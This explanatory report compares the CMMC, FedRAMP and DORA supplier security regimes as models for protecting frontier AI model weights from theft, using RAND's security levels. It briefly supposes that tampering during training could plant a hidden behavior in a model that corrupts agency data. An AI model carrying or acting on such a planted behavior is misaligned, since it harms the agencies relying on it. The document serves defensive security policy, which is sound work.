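# Government Supplier Security Regimes (CMMC, FedRAMP, DORA) as Models for Securing Frontier AI Developers

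## What supplier security regimes are, and why model weights raise the question

A supplier security regime is a government scheme that requires firms to meet security requirements, and to show that they meet them, because of what they supply or whom they supply. Governments set up these schemes when private firms hold sensitive data or provide an essential service, and outsiders cannot easily see how well the firms protect it. The United States has one for defense contractors (CMMC) and another for cloud companies that sell to federal agencies (FedRAMP). The European Union has one for the technology that banks and insurers rely on (DORA).

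Researchers have begun to study such schemes for ways to protect frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of the day, or ones close to them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) compared American regimes in fields from nuclear power to health care. RAND is a nonprofit US research organization whose studies supply much of the vocabulary in this field.

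### The three regimes

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the program through which the US Department of Defense (DoD, which since September 2025 also uses the name Department of War) checks that contractors protect its unclassified information. It applies to contractors, and subcontractors at every tier, whose systems handle federal contract information or controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War's *About CMMC* defines the first as non-public information that the government provides or a firm generates under a contract, and the second as unclassified information that agencies must or may protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. DoD expected its contracting rule to affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce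 Cybersecurity Standards*. Before CMMC, contract clauses already required 110 security measures to protect CUI, but DoD mostly took contractors' word that they had them. An inspector general's audit in 2019 found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected CUI poorly. DoD announced CMMC the same year to move away from "self-attestation", according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). A further rule from the Department of Defense (2025) brought the program into contracts from November 10, 2025, but in July 2026 DoD suspended the next phase, which included mandatory outside audits.

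FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can rely on the result. Federal law makes each agency responsible for the security of its own systems, so without a shared process a cloud company could face much the same examination from one agency after another. The White House budget office founded the program on December 8, 2011, according to FedRAMP's *Our Origin Story*, and an act of December 2022 put it into law. The General Services Administration, the government's property and purchasing agency, runs it. Under the statutory text that FedRAMP publishes, the program covers cloud services "that process unclassified information used by agencies". The White House's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* says the program is meant both to increase agencies' use of commercial cloud services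 and to make that use secure.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025. It binds banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and other financial businesses, which national supervisors oversee. It also reaches their technology suppliers in two ways. A bank must include certain terms in its contracts with a cloud provider, and the three EU-level financial supervisors directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. After the 2008 financial crisis, European rules made banks hold more capital against losses, but capital can't restore service when a data center fails. Many banks had also come to depend on the same few technology companies, over which financial supervisors had little direct power.

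Each regime places the duty on a different party. CMMC imposes it on the supplier through the supplier's own contract. The FedRAMP statute and White House policy require agencies to use the program, as FedRAMP's *Authority & Responsibility* explains, and a cloud company is subject to it only if it wants to sell to them. DORA governs suppliers mostly through duties it places on banks.

### What a thief gets from model weights

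A trained AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The finished weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the gap between training and running costs explains why weights are attractive to steal. A thief who copies them avoids the data collection, research and training run, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. An attacker might infer the architecture from the weights. The architecture is also harder to keep secret than the weights, because many more engineers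 need to know it and one of them could memorize it. The weights run to terabytes, and few people need to read them in full for their work.

Theft of model weights is hard to undo because the owner cannot recall a copy. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machines. RAND cited leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, though it treated only one as a clear case of a leading model leaking permanently. Both leaks seem to have come from people with authorized access, not from spies.

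A state has its own reasons to want a copy of a model's weights. A copy would close part of a technological gap without the chips and engineers needed for a training run, which matters most to a government that cannot buy enough advanced chips. The state could also remove the developer's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research with nobody monitoring the requests. Developers have treated such uses as possible. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic said in May 2025 it could not rule out that its latest Claude model could help someone develop biological weapons, and that Google tightened security when a Gemini model approached the company's threshold for assisting damaging cyberattacks. States also have the means to steal weights. According to press reports cited by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone.

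### RAND's five security levels

Stopping an intelligence service requires very different defenses from stopping a hobbyist, so RAND's 2024 report proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | What the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack indiscriminately |
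| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups for which the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year |
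| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

For each security level, RAND listed the measures it estimated a developer would need at minimum, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It offered the lists as guidance rather than enforceable rules, but they overlap with the supplier regimes. The SL3 list includes the requirements of CMMC's highest level, and the SL4 list includes FedRAMP's High standard.

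The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND accordingly makes a weaker claim for SL5. A system at the first four levels "can likely" stop its attackers, while for SL5 it need only be plausible that the system can. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable and expected that a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

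The scale has since become a common way to state a security target, and people are still extending it in 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts it into five parallel levels for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which a person can give away in a short conversation. A draft standard from the same year, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, starts to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements for AI data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, proposes a national program to reach that level. The draft standard and the proposed program both suggest that developers do not yet meet SL5.

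### Three reasons to regulate a supplier's security

The bodies that set up the regimes in Mitch and colleagues' comparison all believed that firms left to themselves would provide too little security. Their reasons differed, and the reason behind a regime largely determines whom it covers and what it can require.

In a tightly connected sector, one careless firm can bring down the rest. A power failure in Ontario in 1965 left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The electricity industry responded with voluntary reliability rules, but some companies did not fully follow them, and Congress made standards mandatory after a larger blackout in 2003. The payment card industry had a similar problem with fraud and wrote its own rules.

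Elsewhere the worry is catastrophic harm to outsiders. If thieves take dangerous material from a chemical plant, or a reactor releases radiation, most of the victims have no stake in the company, and so the company has too little reason to pay for the protection that the danger warrants. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of the chemical sites in question. (The program that regulated security there lost its statutory authority in 2023.)

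Other regimes protect data that a firm holds for someone else, such as patients' health records or government information. Mitch and colleagues argue that when the data belong to the government, the regime serves to let an agency contract work out to private firms without weakening security, rather than to correct a market failure.

CMMC and FedRAMP are data-protecting regimes. CMMC applies when covered government information sits on a contractor's system, and FedRAMP applies when a cloud service processes information that agencies use. Neither depends on how valuable or dangerous the supplier's own property is. CMMC would not require a contractor to protect a design worth billions if the design contained no covered information and sat on systems that handled none. Mitch and colleagues concentrated on American regimes and did not analyze DORA, but DORA looks closer to the electricity case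 because a failure at one supplier can stop many banks at once.

The weights of a commercial model are normally the developer's property, but their theft is a public matter because the thief might use them to harm other people. The argument for regulating chemical plants and reactors also rests on potential harm to others. Mitch and colleagues apply it to AI, arguing that the public would bear most of the harm.

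The weak-link argument applies less directly to AI companies, because a break-in at one does not shut down its competitors the way one utility's failure can cause neighboring utilities to fail. Mitch and colleagues frame it as a problem of competition, in which a developer that suspects its rivals of skimping on security has reason to skimp too. The argument also seems to hold in a more literal sense. If several developers have similarly capable models, a foreign intelligence service needs to steal only the least protected one, so excellent security at the others does little to protect the public.

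Data protection is also partly relevant to AI. Agencies now use frontier models, and a model tampered with during development could mislead an agency that relied on it for military or intelligence work. But agencies access several of these models through government-approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues observe that this lets developers serve agencies without applying the full set of controls to the environments where they build the models.

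The difference matters when a firm declines government contracts. A company that finds CMMC too burdensome can give up defense work, and the regime still serves its purpose because the company doesn't receive the government's information. An AI developer that turned down government contracts would still have its weights, and the risk of their theft would be the same.

### Would developers protect weights anyway?

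Developers have good reasons to guard weights even without a law, since the weights are among their most valuable property and a theft would damage their reputation. Several have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Many also have much more money and expertise than a small defense subcontractor. Compulsory standards could also do harm. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules may shut out smaller companies and slow American developers while competitors in China work under looser ones.

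AI developers are racing one another, and security takes money and slows work down, so a company that fears falling behind has a motive to cut corners. Former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax approach for that reason. The published frameworks were voluntary when Mitch and colleagues reviewed them in 2025, and they differed on how to assess a model's capabilities, when to tighten security and which controls to use. Not every developer accepted that advanced AI could threaten society. Meta's chief AI scientist at the time had dismissed talk of such a threat as "preposterously ridiculous".

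Experience in other industries supports the reply but does not settle the matter. For years the US health department relied mainly on health-care organizations to assess their own data security. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found widespread noncompliance. Those audits are evidence about rules that go unchecked, and only indirectly about firms with no rules. Mitch and colleagues also found too little public data to say which regimes produce the best security. They make the choice among their proposed regimes depend largely on how serious policymakers believe the danger is, because there is hardly any record of AI security lapses causing serious public harm.

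A developer's commercial incentive to invest in security depends on the attacker. A company that wants to keep criminals and industrial spies away from its product has a commercial case for something like SL3, but the case weakens above that level. RAND expects SL4 to require far greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and the developer may not lose any customers if a state steals a model for secret use. Most of the benefit of stopping such a theft would go to people outside the company, who have no say in its security budget.

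## What each regime protects, and where its boundary runs

A security assessment covers only some of a supplier's systems, those inside the assessment boundary. A weakness outside the boundary does not count against the supplier, however serious it is. Under CMMC and FedRAMP, the boundary depends largely on where government data is located, while under DORA it depends on what a bank uses a service for.

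### CMMC: contract information

A company comes under CMMC when a defense contract will put federal contract information or CUI on its own unclassified systems. CMMC does not cover federal systems that a contractor runs on the government's behalf. It also exempts very small purchases and contracts exclusively for commercial off-the-shelf products, which are widely sold goods offered to the government unmodified. A firm that sells the Department of Defense (DoD) the same keyboard it sells to everyone else has little reason to receive sensitive information. The off-the-shelf exemption would not help an AI developer that adapted a model for DoD. It may not cover a hosted AI service either, because the federal definition of off-the-shelf concerns items of supply.

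Program managers at the Department of Defense (DoD) choose the CMMC level for each contract, mainly by the type of information involved. Contracts that involve only federal contract information require Level 1, which has 15 requirements. Those that involve controlled unclassified information (CUI) generally require Level 2, which has 110, and DoD adds 24 more at Level 3 for its most critical programs. Before a Level 2 assessment, the contractor sorts its equipment into the five categories explained in DoD's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024).

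| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits CUI | Checks every Level 2 requirement |
| Security protection assets | Tools, people and sites that protect the systems in scope, such as log-monitoring software or network administrators | Checks the requirements relevant to that protection |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Systems that could handle CUI but that company policy keeps from doing so | Reads the security plan, and makes a limited check if something raises questions |
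| Specialized assets | Equipment that the contractor cannot fully secure, such as factory controllers and test gear | Reads the security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets | Systems that cannot handle CUI, or are separated from it, and that do not protect it | Nothing |

Suppose a maker of aircraft parts receives a drawing marked as CUI. The mail server that receives it, the engineer's workstation and the file server that stores it are all CUI assets. The computer-controlled machine that cuts the part is a specialized asset, and the firewall is a security protection asset. The sales team's laptops may share the same network, but if company policy keeps CUI off them, they are risk managed assets, and the assessor may never test them. Level 3, however, treats risk managed assets as CUI assets and subjects specialized assets to the full Level 3 requirements.

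A contractor can shrink the boundary by moving CUI into a separate enclave. It can isolate the enclave physically, by connecting it to nothing else, or logically, by using firewalls and similar barriers to block data transfer. A laptop can stay out of scope if it only displays a remote desktop inside the enclave and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. According to the underlying federal standard, quoted in the Department of Defense guide, this approach lets a firm protect CUI adequately without raising its security elsewhere beyond what its own business requires. That is sensible for a parts maker, but it leaves an AI developer's weights at whatever level of security the company chose for commercial reasons.

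Contractors also hand CUI to outside companies. A cloud provider that holds it must meet FedRAMP's Moderate standard or an equivalent, so CMMC relies on FedRAMP for cloud providers. The assessor examines other kinds of outside services as part of the contractor's assessment.

### FedRAMP: agency data

An agency first has to decide whether FedRAMP applies to its planned use of a service. The answer can differ between uses of the same product. FedRAMP's example is an AI coding assistant, which is in scope when used on a private code repository but not when the code is already public. A public chatbot that staff use only with public or non-sensitive information falls under the exclusion for search engines.

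If the program does apply, someone must decide which parts of the service an assessor will examine. The older concept was the authorization boundary, which included all the components of the system that an official was being asked to approve. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) traces it to a White House circular on federal information systems. This boundary suits a system an agency runs for itself, but a commercial cloud service depends on dozens of other services, from billing to error tracking, and generates large amounts of data about its own operation. FedRAMP drafted guidance on where to draw the boundary but never finalized it. Schellman, a firm that sells compliance assessments, attributes this to disagreement over how much protection different types of data needed.

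FedRAMP released the replacement in May 2025 and put a revised version into its consolidated rules for 2026. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Providers can adopt the rule now. It becomes mandatory for existing services from January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment begins.

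The boundary depends largely on the definitions. "Handle" covers any action taken with information, and "resource" includes staff and policies as well as machines. "Federal customer data" is narrower. FedRAMP (2026) defines it as material that an agency or its users supply to the service, and limits the term to data owned by agency customers. A developer's own weights are therefore not federal customer data, even while they are in the memory of a server answering an agency's question. The server is within the boundary because it handles that question.

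The provider draws the boundary itself, subject to the rules. If the service relies on outside resources that could affect agency data, the provider must document how and why it uses them and how it limits the harm they could cause. The program does not cover software that an agency installs and runs itself.

### DORA: the bank's functions

DORA's stricter duties depend on whether a service supports a "critical or important function". Under the definition in *Chapter I*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the regulation's opening articles, a function qualifies if disrupting it would materially impair a financial firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services. It also qualifies if its failure would materially impair the firm's compliance with its license or with financial services law. Each financial firm keeps its own taxonomy of functions, according to *DORA019*,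 an answer published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor. Two banks could therefore classify the same service differently.

A bank might use one language model both to screen payments for fraud and to draft advertisements. If the screening stopped, the bank might have to delay payments, so it would probably treat that use as supporting a critical function and would need stronger terms in its contract with the supplier. Drafting advertisements would not justify those terms, even if the same weights on the same servers did both jobs.

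This definition is based on disruption and failure, and theft of model weights need not cause either. After a thief copies the weights, the original model keeps running and the bank may notice nothing. DORA does require contracts to address data protection, but that requirement is meant to protect the bank's data and its customers' data.

### What this leaves out

CMMC and FedRAMP thus protect a supplier's own most valuable asset only when it shares a system with the government's information or could affect that information.

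FedRAMP's treatment of AI services follows the same pattern. In August 2025 the program began prioritizing certain AI chat services, and FedRAMP (2025) listed five criteria for them, none of which concerns theft of the developer's model. One requires providers to keep customers' data separate, and to keep any model information derived from training on that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. The other four concern business features, demand from agencies, availability on a government purchasing schedule, and readiness for assessment.

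The gap widens when a developer sells through an already approved cloud, because its development systems then don't have to meet the full controls, as Mitch and colleagues noted. Anthropic similarly says that "AI models are software components, not cloud services." Its customers rely on the compliance of whichever platform hosts the model. Anthropic's *Claude for government* describes one version that runs in a dedicated environment inside the FedRAMP High boundary of Palantir, a data-analysis company.

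In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its own FedRAMP Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the interface through which other software uses its models. A frontier developer is now responsible for its own FedRAMP boundary, a case RAND's 2025 observation did not cover. But the authorization is still for a service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes a separate government address for API requests and tighter access restrictions than in the standard enterprise product. Agencies can use all the flagship GPT models in the commercial API, so the same models serve customers inside and outside the boundary.

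Direct authorization probably does more for the developer's wider security than selling through a host. Administrators or a login system that control both the government service and the research network belong in the assessment because they could affect agency data. A developer can avoid much of this wider assessment by separating the two environments, as contractors do with a CMMC enclave.

### A worked example: five copies of one model

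A hypothetical AI lab trains a model on its own cluster and sells it to agencies through another company's authorized government cloud. It also runs a commercial service that a European bank uses to screen payments. The lab has one small defense contract and keeps the contract's documents in an isolated enclave. Copies of the model's weights would sit in at least five places. The table applies the published scope rules to each place.

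| Where the copy sits | Would a CMMC assessor examine it? | Would a FedRAMP assessor? | Would DORA reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | No | Probably not | Unlikely |
| Research storage | No | No | No |
| Evaluation systems | No | No | No |
| Commercial serving | No | No | In part, through the bank's contract |
| Government serving | No, but a defense contractor that puts CUI there needs the cloud to meet FedRAMP requirements | Yes, as part of the host's service | No |

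Some of these answers depend on the data the lab handles. If DoD gave the lab test questions marked as CUI, and the lab ran them on its evaluation systems, those systems would become CUI assets and the weights on them would be protected incidentally. Fine-tuning a model on CUI would also bring part of the training cluster into scope. A lab that wanted to keep its CMMC boundary small would do this work on separate machines.

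FedRAMP's rule is ambiguous about the training cluster, which is why the answer is "probably not" rather than "no." Someone who tampered with a model during training might plant a hidden behavior that later leaked or corrupted an agency's data. An assessor could therefore argue that the cluster is "likely" to affect the integrity of federal customer data, since FedRAMP defines "likely" only as a reasonable degree of probability based on context. In the hosted arrangement, the host's paperwork might instead list the lab's systems as an outside resource and note how the host limits the risk.

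Even on the broader reading, the rule would cover tampering but not theft. A spy who reads the weights without changing them has no effect on the agency's data. Some defenses, such as strict limits on who can log in, work against both kinds of attack. A digital signature, however, can reveal that someone altered a file but can't stop anyone from copying it.

The government copy may well be the best protected of the five, but that does little to prevent theft, because a thief can take the same weights from research storage.

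### A boundary drawn around the weights

A scope defined by the weights could reuse much of CMMC's structure. Any system that stored, loaded or transmitted the weights would take the place of a CUI asset, which would bring in all five locations in the example, backups and the links between them. The scope would also include systems that protect the weights, such as those that manage encryption keys, logins and logs. Any machine with a path to the weights that the lab had not effectively closed would be in scope too. The boundary would also have to include administrators and researchers who can read or export the weights.

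CMMC's exemption for remote desktops suggests a way to keep the scope manageable. A researcher who sends prompts to a model and reads the answers never holds the weights, so a rule could leave that researcher's laptop out of scope, provided that the interface could not return the weights. Labs would then have a reason to keep fewer copies of the weights in fewer places. A lab that confined its weights to a small enclave would be protecting the asset a thief would want, whereas a contractor that isolates CUI under CMMC can leave its other valuable property as exposed as before.

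The regulator would also need to decide which files the rule covers. Training produces intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and engineers make compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware and fine-tuned copies for particular tasks. A late checkpoint or a compressed copy may be nearly as useful to a thief as the released model, so a rule that covered only the final file would leave out valuable copies. Covering every file, however, would impose heavy security on early checkpoints of little value. Either rule would have to name the research know-how behind the model separately to protect it.

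Copies of the weights held by other companies are harder to cover. FedRAMP's exclusion for software that agencies install themselves makes sense when the concern is a vendor's access to agency data. But installing a model can put a full set of weights on machines the developer does not control. A scope based on weights would have to include the customer, the cloud host and the data center operator, and someone would have to decide which of them is responsible for the copy.

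The duties would also have to start earlier. Under CMMC and FedRAMP, they begin when a company seeks government work, but a model is worth stealing once its training is far enough along, possibly months before anyone can buy it. Congress has named model weights in a definition of covered AI for defense procurement, but a duty that begins with a purchase would also start too late.

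## The control lists, measured against the threat to model weights

Inside the assessment boundary, a supplier must meet a control baseline, the list of security measures for its level. The American baselines, CMMC's and FedRAMP's, both draw on SP 800-53, a catalog of about a thousand controls and enhancements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. DORA has no such catalog and mostly sets out results that a bank must achieve.

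### CMMC: from 15 requirements to 134

The 15 requirements at CMMC Level 1 come from a standard federal contract clause. A firm must give accounts only to authorized people, verify their identities and limit what each account can do. It must also escort visitors, wipe old disks, run antivirus software, fix known flaws promptly and keep public-facing systems on a separate part of the network. A competent small office already does most of this. Level 1 doesn't require encryption, multifactor authentication or logs of user activity, so it falls short even of RAND's SL1, which includes all three.

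Level 2 has the same 110 requirements as NIST's SP 800-171 Revision 2. NIST replaced that revision in 2024, but the Department of War still enforces it, although it has suspended outside audits. NIST wrote the list by starting from the SP 800-53 baseline for moderately sensitive systems and removing controls that only a federal agency would need, controls unrelated to confidentiality, and controls it expected firms to have anyway. The remaining requirements fall into 14 families. Access control has 22 requirements and communications protection has 16, while personnel security has only two, which require firms to screen people before giving them access and to protect the information when they leave or change jobs.

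The focus on confidentiality suits model weights, because theft is a loss of confidentiality. A developer that applied Level 2 to its research cluster would use encryption, log activity by individual user, block network traffic unless specifically allowed, and restrict removable drives. RAND includes SP 800-171 among its SL3 measures.

The 24 additional requirements at Level 3 come from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled attackers, often working for states, who pursue one target for months or years. NIST assumed such attackers will sometimes get in. A Level 3 contractor must therefore run a security operations center around the clock, have an incident team that can deploy within 24 hours, search for intruders its alarms have missed, and conduct penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) at least once a year.

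DoD left out 11 of the 35 enhanced requirements in SP 800-172, including enhanced vetting of staff and dual authorization, under which two people must approve a sensitive operation. Both would belong near the top of a list of controls for model weights, because a single trusted employee could do irreversible damage.

### How a requirement becomes a test

A rule that says "use multifactor authentication" leaves room for argument about which accounts it covers. NIST's companion guide, SP 800-171A, breaks the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives, each a statement that an assessor can find true or false. The multifactor requirement has four:

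1. The firm has identified its privileged accounts, such as those of administrators.
2. Privileged accounts need multifactor authentication for local access.
3. Privileged accounts need it for access over a network.
4. Ordinary accounts need it for access over a network.

The assessor can examine documents and settings, interview administrators and test the login. Suppose a lab enforces multifactor authentication on every network login, but an administrator standing at a server can log in with only a password. The lab fails the second objective and so does not fully meet the requirement, although CMMC's scoring gives some credit for partial coverage. A lab that enforced multifactor authentication everywhere could still fail the first objective if nobody had identified which accounts were privileged.

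These objectives require a second factor but don't distinguish a six-digit code, which a fake login page can capture, from a hardware security key. RAND accepts text messages and authentication apps at SL1, but at SL2 it recommends hardware keys for sensitive interactions, with a fresh check after a short interval such as 60 seconds. At SL3, it adds approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code. A developer could satisfy the CMMC requirement and still fall well short of what RAND recommends against professional criminals.

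### FedRAMP's three baselines

FedRAMP chooses a baseline of controls according to the harm a breach could cause. Each baseline starts with the controls NIST sets for that level of harm, and FedRAMP adds more for cloud services. The counts below are for Revision 5 of SP 800-53 and include control enhancements.

| Baseline | Harm that a breach could cause | NIST's count | FedRAMP's count |
|---|---|---|---|
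| Low | Limited | 149 | 156 |
| Moderate | Serious | 287 | 323 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 370 | 410 |

The totals are a poor guide to protection against theft. Some of the controls that High adds to Moderate keep a service running through a disaster, which matters to an agency but doesn't prevent theft. Other controls are relevant but loosely worded. FedRAMP High includes one that requires a provider to prevent the exfiltration of information, meaning its unauthorized removal, and to test whether the prevention works. NIST's explanatory text, reproduced in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, suggests methods that range from watching for unusual traffic to disconnecting unneeded network interfaces. A provider that installs monitoring software and one that physically restricts the connection could both pass, even though their chances of stopping an intelligence service would be very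 different.

### DORA's duties, and the case for outcomes

DORA relies much more on outcomes. A bank's management body bears final responsibility for technology risk and must approve the strategy for handling it. The bank has to map the systems and data that support its business, protect them, detect anomalies, restore service after a failure and learn from incidents. It must test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Some larger firms, selected by supervisors, must also undergo simulated attacks based on real threats, normally every three years.

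Authentication is one example of how DORA differs from SP 800-171. DORA requires "strong authentication", and its technical standards name the situations that call for it, including remote and privileged access. The bank chooses the method in line with leading practice. The bank may contract only with technology suppliers that meet appropriate security standards, and for critical functions it must consider whether a supplier uses the most current and highest-quality ones. DORA does not specify these standards.

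RAND sees risks in both flexible frameworks and prescriptive lists. A firm can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, while a prescriptive list can distract a firm from its own weak points. RAND also observes that flexible frameworks lead organizations to very different ideas of adequate security, which is a problem when the public bears the losses. For the strictest of their proposed AI regimes, Mitch and colleagues favor a mix of prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed rules, with protection against attacks by states as an explicit goal. FedRAMP is moving toward specifying outcomes, which it calls Key Security Indicators. The security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers state which attackers they intend to stop.

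Outcome rules are especially hard to apply to weights. Weights can be copied without disrupting anything, so nobody can directly observe whether a rule such as "no state can steal the weights" is being met. A regulator would need a measurable substitute. One of RAND's suggestions, a limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, comes close. An assessor could check compliance against a number, and the developer could decide how to meet it.

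### Seven protections for weights

RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5 include seven kinds of protection directly relevant to weight theft. The table shows the closest requirements in the supplier regimes, treating the weights as the protected information.

| Protection | CMMC Levels 2 and 3 | FedRAMP High | DORA and its technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies | Controls on data flows and removable drives, but no cap on copies | A record of where data is located, but no cap on copies | An inventory of information assets, and mandatory backups |
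| Narrow interfaces | Least privilege | Least privilege | Access on a need-to-know basis |
| Limits on outbound data | Traffic blocked by default; secure transfer between domains at Level 3 | Prevention and testing, with no set limit | Measures against leakage, chosen by the bank |
| Protection during computation | No encryption of data in use | Isolation between processes, but no encryption of data in use | Encryption of data in use where necessary, or a separate protected environment |
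| Insider vetting | Screening before access; a response to adverse information at Level 3 | Screening and rescreening | Staff duties and training, but no vetting standard |
| Hardware supply chain | Nothing specific at Level 2; a risk plan at Level 3 | Tamper protection, inspection and checks for counterfeits | General supplier risk, with little on chips |
| Physical security | Locks, visitor escorts and entry logs | The same, with tighter control of equipment rooms | Protection against intrusion and accidents |

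At SL3, RAND recommends keeping weights in a few centrally managed locations where researchers cannot freely copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy. This conflicts with the supplier regimes' concern with continuity. DORA makes a bank keep backups because losing data could harm its customers, but every backup of a model gives a thief another target. At SL5, RAND accepts the risk that a developer who loses a key will permanently lose the data it protects.

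**Interfaces.** Least privilege determines who may open a file. For a defense drawing, a rule can't do much more, because the engineer has to see the drawing to make the part. Few researchers need to see a model's weights in that way, so from SL3 upward RAND would deny direct read access even to authorized staff. Staff could instead use a reviewed service that accepts and returns text, run their own code in an environment with restricted output, or work freely on an isolated network in a room from which no storage device can be removed.

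RAND's limits on access to the weights are probably the largest difference between its benchmarks and the supplier lists, and they would disrupt ordinary work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, requires full access to the weights. It suggests allowing 100 people to run code under output limits, 50 to work on the isolated network and 20 to make copies. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, and others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or infeasible.

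**Outbound data.** Output limits work because model weights are much larger than the answers a model writes. A model may take up a terabyte and a written answer a few kilobytes, so a narrow connection can carry the answers but would take years to carry the model. At SL3, RAND gives the example of an environment that runs researchers' code, where output per year is capped at 1 percent of the weights' size. At SL4, the limit covers all connections, with a combined cap of perhaps 5 percent a year, and hardware enforces it so that an intruder who controls the software cannot lift it.

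RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could still be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory, so a one-terabyte model counts as 100 gigabytes. RAND also suggests a monthly output quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to export 100 gigabytes, but 50 compromised accounts would need only two months. The quotas would also add up to far more than 1 percent a year. An assessor would therefore have to check the combined limit as well as the individual ones.

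RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether output limits are worth having. Some thought them very effective, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and damaging. The limits also do little to protect the know-how behind a model. In its 2026 study, RAND identified 44 ways to steal that know-how.

**Protection during computation.** Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage and on the network, but a computer normally decrypts the file to use it. Confidential computing keeps data inside a protected area of the chip, where even the machine's administrator cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was an important next step, though the technology for AI chips was immature. The technology still had gaps in March 2026. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on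 a separate processor, and commercial designs did not try to resist physical attacks. Unlike most of the supplier rules, DORA's technical standards address data in use, but they also let a bank rely on a separate protected environment.

**Insiders.** A single criminal-records check can satisfy a requirement to "screen" staff. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes extensive screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and training for their colleagues on what to report. RAND cites a DoD study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behavior or changes before the arrest. For SL4, RAND points to the program the US military uses to judge the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons.

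**Hardware and buildings.** FedRAMP High goes furthest of the supplier lists on hardware, but RAND's SL4 goes further, recommending that every device should pass an audit of its source code. RAND described graphics chips and network cards as a particularly large gap. The supplier lists cover doors, visitors and equipment rooms reasonably well, but they are weaker on the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which a well-equipped spy can sometimes read from a distance. SP 800-53 has a control for this, but NIST did not include it in any of its three baselines.

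### The attacker behind each list

Most of the supplier lists do not name an attacker. CMMC Level 1 describes basic hygiene, SP 800-171 is based on how sensitive the information is, and FedRAMP's levels are based on the consequences of a breach. DORA treats an attack as one cause of disruption among several, alongside software faults and failed suppliers. Only CMMC Level 3 draws on a document written to defend against persistent, highly capable attackers. RAND was cautious about Level 3 in 2024. It expected the requirements to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors", so it placed them at SL3.

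FedRAMP High is only one entry on RAND's SL4 list, so meeting it does not by itself bring a developer to SL4. The list also includes hardware limits on output, a security team of about 100 people, and four independent layers of defense (SL3 has two and SL5 has eight), each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights and judged eight of them feasible for states but not for criminals and other less capable attackers. Because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another, a developer could satisfy all 410 controls in FedRAMP High and still lose its weights through a route that none of them adequately covers.

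### Lists written for AI

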